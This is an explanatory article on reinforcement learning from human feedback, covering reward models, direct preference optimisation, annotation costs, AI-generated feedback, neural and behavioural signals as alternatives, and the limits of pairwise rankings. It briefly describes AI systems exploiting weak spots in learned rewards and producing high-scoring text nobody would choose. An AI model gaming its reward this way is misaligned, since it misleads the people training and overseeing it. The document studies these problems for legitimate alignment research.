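# Human preference rankings as alignment data, and neural and behavioural signals as alternatives

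## How human rankings become a reward for an AI system

Alignment data is information about what people want from an AI system, in a form that developers can use to train it. It includes example answers written by people, corrections, ratings, and choices between two outputs. Language models need this data because developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and a model with only this training continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training on what people want, gave the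 name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

People do write some model answers for AI systems to learn from, but many goals are easier to recognise than to demonstrate or put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. This choice is a pairwise comparison, and several comparisons over the same set of outputs make up a ranking. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) note the usual argument for comparisons, that they are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for using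 these comparisons to shape an AI system's behaviour.

### One comparison, followed through training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career. The model writes two answers. Answer A has five short suggestions about work, such as asking for a different project. Answer B is longer and warmer, but most of its ideas amount to taking a holiday. A labeller, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, reads both and picks A. The training data records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the labeller's reason or how close the decision was.

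The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually make one from a language model by swapping its last layer, the part that produces words, for a part that produces the score. The difficulty is that no one has said what score answer A deserves. All the data contains is choices, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone has used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

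P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person picks A. That chance rises to about 73% if A is ahead by 1, 88% if A is ahead by 2, and 95% if A is ahead by 3. If B is ahead by 1, it falls to about 27%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 104 and 103. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points predicts how often one beats the other in the same way.

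Training then adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. Suppose the labeller chose A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. The formula gives A a 27% chance, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31. The push on the score gap is proportional to the probability given to the rejected answer (0.73 before the reversal, 0.27 after), so choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model learns to give higher scores to answers with the features that chosen answers tend to share, and it can then score answers that no person has read.

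*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned human rankings into a reward for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. To get more comparisons from each prompt, the team asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs (6 from four answers, 36 from nine). Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. The team therefore kept each prompt's pairs together during training. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts. In a test that left some labellers' rankings out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the others 69.6% of the time. Both figures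 are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, about 73%.

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges anything at this stage, which is why a limited number of human choices can steer a very large amount of training. There is one brake. The training objective is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

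score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only accurate for answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the language model can produce text that scores well but that nobody would choose. The method worked well for InstructGPT, as judged by labellers, who preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

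### The same choices without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method starts from the known result that the model maximising the penalised objective above gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would mean summing over every possible answer, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The formula then gives the chance of the labeller's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train on the recorded pairs directly.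 Training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with most weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires raising the probability of each token in a 200-token chosen answer by only about 5%, if the probability of the rejected answer doesn't change. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as standard RLHF. It is simpler and takes less computation, but it uses the same choices and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so any fault in either affects it too.

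### From video clips to chatbots

Learning from people's judgements is older than language models. In an early system called TAMER, people scored a software agent's actions as it acted. Christiano and colleagues scaled up this kind of learning in 2017, with agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them, and typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. While the agent practised, people compared new clips of it and the reward model updated on their choices. Collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they can make mistakes even when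 one clip is obviously better.

The agents learned most of the original tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, which covered less than 1% of what they did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which no one had a reward function.

Researchers began applying the method to text in 2019, at first for tasks such as summarising. In early 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, the company said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

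### Where comparisons stand in 2026

RLHF is now used alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one or by running tests on code. No such program exists for a trip plan or a short story. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that the greatest recent gains in reasoning and tool use came from verifiable rewards. Human comparisons are still used to teach models to follow instructions and behave safely. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but need people's choices and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need something a machine can check.

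The other alternative is feedback from AI. A language model replaces the human labeller and compares the outputs, or grades them against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. This costs far less than paying a person. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but has biases that can spread through everything the model learns.

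Developers have drawn different conclusions from this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, reports dropping the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself judges answers against rubrics, and its developers needed only a small set of human annotations. Nvidia has kept more of the older method. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), its researchers used RLHF with a reward model whose training data included human comparisons, some of them from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The reward model is "generative", a newer kind that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains the change by citing evidence that generative reward models generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry ones and are harder to game.

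The amount of human data used to train the leading closed models is not public. Lambert, whose text runs to late November 2026, reports that companies still often regard human data as a major technical advantage, and he expects that AI feedback will never fully replace it. People's judgements therefore remain scarce and valuable, mostly where no program can check the result, and companies would pay for a cheaper or richer source of them.

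### Signals that nobody gives on purpose

Comparisons, ratings, corrections and thumbs-downs are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that a person gives on purpose. An implicit signal is a measurement of a person's brain, body or behaviour that someone else reads as a judgement, though the person did not give it as one. Lambert mentions some that need no equipment, such as how long a user stays on a page, whether they close the tab, and whether they ask the model the same question again. The distinction depends more on the person's purpose than on the device. For example, when a user picks one of several pictures from an image generator, they are just getting the picture they came for, but the company may record the choice as a comparison.

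Measuring other implicit signals requires instruments, which differ greatly in speed. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds but locates them only roughly. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much is absorbed by blood near the brain's surface, which varies with the blood's oxygen level. Blood flow responds slowly, so the signal peaks about five seconds after the brain activity that causes it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood oxygen, with a similar delay, but it covers the whole brain and is accurate to within a few millimetres. The person has to lie still in a large scanner. An eye tracker films the eyes and calculates where they are pointing, at rates from tens of times a second to a thousand or more.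 It can also measure pupil size, which changes over roughly a second.

None of these instruments outputs a preference, so researchers train a decoder, a model that estimates the person's judgement from the recording. They usually train it on cases where they already know that judgement.

### From intent to behaviour

Alignment data from any source connects what a person wants to how a system behaves through five stages: intent, judgement, recorded signal, learned reward and trained behaviour. Intent is what the person wants the system to do, as they would state it with the relevant facts in view. The user who asked about their career may have wanted to stay in their job and enjoy it more, or may have wanted permission to leave. A judgement is someone's verdict on particular outputs, and the recorded signal is the record of that verdict, such as a click or a change in voltage. The reward model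 generalises from many such signals, and training pushes the system's behaviour towards whatever the model scores highly.

Each step can lose or distort something. In ordinary RLHF, the first step is a weak point because the labeller who picked answer A is not the user who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts that were too unclear, but acknowledged that these inferences might still be wrong. The step from judgement to record is much shorter, since the labeller only has to decide and click.

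Unlike labellers' rankings, implicit signals such as sensor readings and usage logs can come directly from the user who had the intent, so no labeller has to guess it. But these signals are an indirect and uncertain record of the user's judgement, since a jump in voltage or a second look at a paragraph can have many causes besides approval or disapproval. A decoder's accuracy, however high, measures only how well it infers the judgement from the signal, not whether the judgement fitted the intent or what a system will do once its training rewards it for producing the signal.

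## What it costs to collect rankings

Proposals to replace rankings usually start from their cost. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025), which proposes inferring preferences from EEG instead, cites the work of selecting and training labellers and coordinating them at scale. Published figures support the complaint for only some kinds of material. A labeller can earn two cents or two dollars for one choice, depending mostly on how much they have to read and think about. Developers pay more if they want several opinions on each pair, specialist labellers, or new labels every time the model changes.

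### Time and pay

Comparing text takes longer than the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on each pair of video clips. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements on short chatbot conversations, averaging just under a minute each. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a source document. Each choice took 419 seconds, even after the team removed outliers to reduce the effect of breaks. At that speed an annotator produces about 8.6 labels an hour.

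Pay varies too. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese earned $18 an hour for their work on *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural awareness. Crowdworkers earned £9 (about $12) an hour labelling TikTok comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). Their labels cost only 8 cents each, but they judged single comments rather than comparing pairs. The table applies the $18 rate to the three times above.

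| What people compared | Time per choice | Choices per hour | Wages per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1–2 seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | 720–1,200 | 1.5–2.5 cents |
| Short chatbot conversations (He and colleagues) | 57 seconds | 63 | 29 cents |
| Long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | 8.6 | $2.10 |

These sums leave out recruitment, training and management, but real projects have reported similar costs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 to 70 cents per pair, with annotators spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $1.30 per sample, calculated by dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker bill by the number of samples it produced. That project collected attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the figure only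 roughly approximates the price of a comparison.

What the developer gets for this money is small. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it carries that much only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If p is the chance of one outcome, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which falls to 0.53 bits when a reward model can already predict the choice with 88% confidence. An hour of careful reading in the document task therefore yields at most 8.6 bits.

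Clicking takes almost no time. When annotators in the same experiment also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the whole task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the choice alone. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of choosing, which already required annotators to read both answers closely and work out what they thought of them. A sensor that replaced the click but still needed people to read and react to both answers would save little of the roughly seven minutes that choosing takes.

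### Second opinions and specialists

One label per pair is often not enough, because people disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a pool of 16 experts, three of whom judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, for a total of 16,953 labels. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

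Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 71.4% if q is about 0.83. On these assumptions, a single label gives only about a third of a bit of information about which report is better. A majority vote of three is right about 92% of the time, so tripling the cost removes a little over half of the errors. On questions of taste, there may be no better report, and more votes then only measure more precisely what most people like.

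Developers often collect only one label per comparison. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on just one of the four, picked at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators, which makes at least 121,000 judgements. Two outside vendors supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. They could search the web but not consult a language model, and they had to justify every choice in a sentence or two.

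The resulting agreement was high, at 0.89 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the team calculated it after keeping only the three annotations per comparison that agreed best and discarding comparisons where even those three were far apart. Weighted kappa also penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The figure describes the cleaned dataset, and Nvidia had to pay for the discarded judgements as well.

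Label quality depends on annotators' training and tools as well as their number. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for Liu and colleagues over nine months. In one test, the same annotators checked three similar batches of data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines written for each pair, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. The cheapest human labels may therefore be poor value.

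### Labels go out of date

Training changes a model's answers, so comparisons of its old answers gradually become less useful. Developers can collect all their comparisons at the start, using the original model's answers (offline), collect more at intervals (periodic), or update the model after each small batch (online). Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a model with 9 billion parameters. Their best online method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. They also project a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed once the online method has a million, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well past the data.

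Fresh labels can thus cut the total number needed, but training has to pause while people provide them. The online method updates after every 64 choices, so collecting 20,000 choices means about 310 pauses. DeepMind's experiment avoided these pauses by simulating the human choices with a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, that chose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

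### Choosing which pairs to show

The other part of DeepMind's saving came from choosing more informative pairs to compare. For each prompt, the system wrote 16 answers, and 100 slightly different reward estimates predicted the choice for every possible pair. The simulated labeller saw the pair on which these predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The reward model could learn from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral.", but would have learned almost nothing from one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

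Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested pair selection in a simpler setting. They gave 100 simulated items hidden values and had simulated raters compare them, with noise and ties. They then measured how well each method's estimated values correlated with the hidden ones. The baseline was the usual method of comparing random pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. It works in rounds and favours pairs with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when one item is almost certain to win. A third method, Borda–Copeland, compares all 4,950 possible pairs and ranks the items by number of wins.

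Swiss InfoGain was the best choice for small and medium budgets in tests of 500 to 20,000 comparisons, averaged over 100 random runs. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons, and random pairs with Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500. The size of the saving is less certain because the paper reports that Swiss InfoGain used around 550 comparisons in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in another. The claimed saving of 86% over random pairs fits the second figure.

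A tournament also needs many items that people can sensibly compare with one another. It works better for a hundred clips of a robot attempting one task than for chatbot data, where each prompt has only a few answers of its own and the reward model must later score answers that nobody compared.

For language models, the evidence on pair selection is mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Its new methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, almost the opposite of the Swiss InfoGain rule. The two rules serve different purposes. Comparing closely matched items gives more information about the ranking, but a pair with a clear difference can be a better example for fine-tuning a model, even if the label was easy to guess.

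*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by one active selection method, always using fresh answers from the current model. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates, and it made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in the general ability of a weaker model. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and AI judges supplied the labels, so the results may not hold for larger models or human raters. They suggest that random pairs are already quite informative when the answers are fresh, and that part of the saving credited to active selection may come from using fresh answers.

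### AI feedback, the cheap substitute

Replacing human raters with language models saves the most money. In a typical setup, Banerjee and colleagues had one model write conversations that ended in two alternative answers, and a second model judge each pair 32 times. They shuffled the order of the answers because judges can favour a position, and used the majority verdict as the label. Writing and labelling each pair cost 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. They estimate that human data for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much.

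They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the data each budget could buy. Most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more data made little difference or made the models slightly worse. $1,000 bought only 769 human examples, which barely helped. With 10,000 examples, which cost $13,000, the best human dataset beat the AI data's best result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched AI data on summaries. Mixing the two sources didn't help.

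This comparison favours AI data in some respects. An AI judge decided which trained models were better, and the human and AI datasets contained different conversations, so they differed in more than their labels. The human data also varied a lot in quality. The worst source used Reddit comment scores as a proxy for preferences, and training on it made every model less helpful.

How often AI judges disagree with people depends heavily on the task:

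- In *TaP* (2025), AI and human annotators agreed on close to 80% of general preference pairs, and sometimes on as many as 90%. People agreed with each other on nearly 80%.
- In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), AI labels matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge of research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The sample was just 50 judgements.
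- In *DSArena* (2026), a test of AI agents on data analysis, three recent judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) each agreed with human votes on only 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since no judge can match two people who disagree with each other. But the AI judges in *DSArena* differed from people systematically, leaning more towards analyses with many tool calls and generated files, while people leaned more towards quick results and visually richer reports. The two sets of votes also ranked the agents differently. Collecting more AI votes doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

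AI judges still need human judgement, either as training examples or as a check on their work. When Liu and colleagues used AI judges alone to filter preference data, their reward model's score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people did the filtering. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points to the AI-only result. Harada and Oseki also raise a problem of circularity, because a model that supplies the feedback has to be aligned itself, and somebody has to establish that it is.

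An implicit signal has to compete on price with AI labels, at 1 to 2 cents each, and with choices between long answers, at $2.10 each. To match the AI labels, a person who earns $18 an hour would have to generate 900 to 1,800 usable labels an hour, before counting the cost of the equipment or the calibration labels that a decoder needs. The $2.10 choice is easier to match if the signal can shorten the reading or provide more than one bit from it. Signals from people who are already using a product for their own purposes cost nothing in wages.

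## What a ranking leaves out

More comparisons show a developer more precisely how people vote on each pair of answers, but not how much better the winner was, whether the voters noticed what separated the two answers, or whether the winner had misled them. Rankings don't record these facts, so collecting more rankings can't recover them. A replacement that supplied even one of these facts would be worth more than the wages it saved.

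### Order without size

Comparisons are ordinal data, which rank answers without showing how much better one answer is than another. Cardinal data include the size of these differences. A developer who only wants the best answer to one question doesn't need the sizes, but they matter when a change to the model improves some answers and worsens others, as happens constantly during training. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss.

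Their proof that comparisons can't settle such trade-offs uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. A developer who cares mostly about the first prompt prefers model 1, while one who cares mostly about the second prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would supply the same comparisons. A training method that uses only comparisons must therefore return the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and its rival has better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The rival still wins two of the three comparisons.

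Zhao and colleagues worked out how much a developer can lose this way. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of strategies for answering, and later training as learning which strategy to use on which question. There are far more questions than strategies, and the model can't distinguish all the questions, so each strategy has to serve many of them. Every answer has a true value, and the developer wants the highest average value. The labeller has no biases, makes no mistakes, and will compare any two strategies' answers to any question, without limit and at any point in training.

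In a small example adapted from theirs, a model has three strategies but can't tell three questions apart, so it must answer them all with the same strategy.

| Strategy | Value on question 1 | Value on question 2 | Value on question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C isn't the best choice for any of the three questions, but it comes close on each and has the highest total. The labeller ranks the strategies A, C, B on the first two questions and B, C, A on the third. Across all the pairwise comparisons, A wins four, C wins three and B wins two. When the model can't tell the questions apart, standard RLHF amounts to counting these wins (voting theorists call this the Borda count), so it picks A.

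Now suppose C is worth only 0.1 on each question. The labeller's rankings stay the same, but C's total drops to 0.3 and A really is the best choice. The two cases produce identical data, so no training method can get both right.

Collecting comparisons online and at scale helped in DeepMind's experiment, but it doesn't help in this example because the developer already has every possible comparison, free of noise. Asking again would only produce the same ranking.

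The general result is that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some set of values on which the method does badly. On those values, the best model the developer could have reached is better than the one they get by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that real objectives come close to it. The loss is most serious where the model has to use one habit in many situations. If the model in the example could recognise question 3, it could use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and nobody would need to know any distances.

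Zhao and colleagues think preference rankings can undervalue backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its work and try another route. Backtracking wastes effort on easy problems but prevents mistakes on hard ones, and a model often can't predict which kind it faces. They took 50 maths and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human labeller. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That is a sensible choice when both answers are correct, but it penalises a habit that helps on other questions. Because the labeller was a model, the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often people do the same.

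People's inconsistent choices might reveal the distances between answers that a ranking leaves out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% to 5% split between two answers implies a larger gap than a 60% to 40% split. Earlier theoretical work showed that this can be enough to find the best model when choices follow the formula exactly. Zhao and colleagues reply that a developer cannot check whether choices follow the formula, and that a modest change to it brings the problem back. If the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values, then values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same votes as 0.009 and 0.001, and the worst case grows in direct proportion to the number of strategies.

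Whitfill and Slocum give a more concrete version of this reply. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The votes are almost unanimous in both cases, though the difference in medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one vote per pair, so there is usually no percentage to interpret.

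### Asking for the size as well

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking people directly how much better one answer is than the other. Using a standard method from economics, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one, although no money changed hands. Their public dataset contains more than 25,000 of these judgements. In one pair with a high price, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair priced at 0.13, both answers defined "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal. Training then adjusts the model so that the gap between its scores for the two answers matches the price, whereas ordinary training only teaches it to predict which answer is preferred.

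The labellers reported that naming a price made each item take roughly 6% to 10% longer. If the same were true of the $2.10 choice between long answers, recording the size of the preference would add 13 to 21 cents, much less than the cost of a second opinion.

In the clearest test, two models differed on just three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and training on choices 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The difference was smaller in ordinary chatbot training, where the two trained models favoured the better answer in held-out pairs about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each pair by its price gave 56.7% for prices and 52.8% for choices, so training on prices did better on the pairs that mattered more, but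 by only a few points. Training on choices did better where the answers differed only in style.

Prices have problems too. Some people name larger sums than others for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each labeller's prices to a common spread, but this also removes any real difference in how strongly people care. A price reflects how much the labeller values the improvement, but the labeller usually isn't the person who needed the medical advice.

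A developer may not need many cardinal ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the loss stays within a constant factor even though the number of ratings grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. These ratings could be as simple as flags on especially bad answers. Response times are another possible source of this information, since people tend to decide faster when the gap between two answers is large.

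### Close in value, or hard to tell apart

A vote of 52% to 48% looks like a verdict that two answers are about equally good. It could also mean that one is much better and hardly anyone noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the difference with one formula:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, so 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A and 2 means an 88% chance. In the Bradley–Terry model, they are the difference between two scores. The values are those a person would assign after taking in everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that determines how much the difference in value affects the vote. The default covers any influence on the choice unrelated to this difference, such as the order of the answers,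 their format or their length.

The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people study the evidence only as long as a better decision is worth the effort. Attention is low when the relevant facts are hard to find. Xing uses the formula as a simplification motivated by the theory and does not claim to derive it in full.

Suppose answer A gives sound legal advice, answer B relies on a repealed law, and the difference in value is 2. With attention at 1 and no default, 88% of raters choose A. If checking the law is tedious and attention falls to 0.05, the log odds are 0.1 and only 52% choose A. Careful raters would also split 52 to 48 between two good answers whose values differ by 0.1. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats both as near-ties. If B is also better formatted, with a default of 0.3 in its favour, the log odds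 become −0.2 and only 45% choose A, so collecting more votes would make the developer more confident that B is better.

Low attention does little harm to the ranking if it is equally low for every pair and there is no default, because it only shrinks all the scores by the same factor. It does more harm when some differences are easier to see than others. In Xing's main example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, and e is a small positive number.

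| Comparison | Difference in true value | Attention | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these votes. If A is e ahead of B, and B is 5e ahead of C, then A should be 6e ahead of C. In the votes, A is only e ahead of C, so the Bradley–Terry model can fit them only approximately.

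Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two scores a and b. When e is small and each pair gets the same number of votes, fitting the model is almost the same as minimising the squared errors:

(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)²

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to a and b are both zero, which gives two equations:

2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e

The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, so the model ranks B above A, although A is truly better and a majority prefers it to B. B gets much more credit for beating C than A does, because the difference between B and C was easy to see, while the larger difference between A and C was hard to see.

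The reversal also occurs when e is larger. If e is 0.4, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Solving the equations exactly gives B a score of about 1.11 and A about 0.98. A million more votes would make the percentages more precise, but B would still rank first.

A developer who counted majorities would rank A first here, but this works only because the example has no defaults. Xing proves that if the defaults can be anything, any set of values is consistent with any set of votes. Even if all defaults are zero, any values that agree with the majorities will fit the votes, given the right attention for each pair. A larger reward model can't solve this problem, because the votes don't contain the information needed to separate value from attention.

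### What low attention costs

Even when the votes do contain the answer, low attention makes it expensive to extract. Suppose there is no default, the developer knows the size of the difference between two answers, and the only question is which is better. Xing shows that the number of independent labels needed is at least

4(1 − 2a)² / (attention² × difference²)

where a is now the error rate the developer will accept. Take an error rate of 5% and a difference of 1. The bound is about 3 labels when attention is 1, and 324 when attention is 0.1. Because the formula squares attention, a tenth of the attention needs about a hundred times the labels. At $2.10 a choice, 324 labels would cost $680, for a single pair.

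Selection rules such as Swiss InfoGain's seek out pairs with votes close to 50%. An even split is the most informative result if the answers are close in value and raters are paying attention. But if raters can't see the difference between the answers, each new vote is close to random, and the rule keeps selecting the pair, which wastes money.

Attention seems to vary a lot. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known exactly. The effect of the same difference on a person's log odds of choosing the closer bar varied by a factor of six between participants, which corresponds to a factor of 36 in Xing's bound. This measure also reflects eyesight and effort, and judging bars is much simpler than judging legal advice.

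### The test on Arena votes

If attention varies between pairs, votes should contain cycles like the one in the example, where the log odds around a loop don't add up to zero. Xing looked for them in 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

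Xing split the log odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. In the three-answer example, the remainder is 31% of the total, measured in squared log odds. On Arena it was 4.2%. Random variation alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share in these averaged 2.5%, and few had a share of 4.2% or more (p = 0.008).

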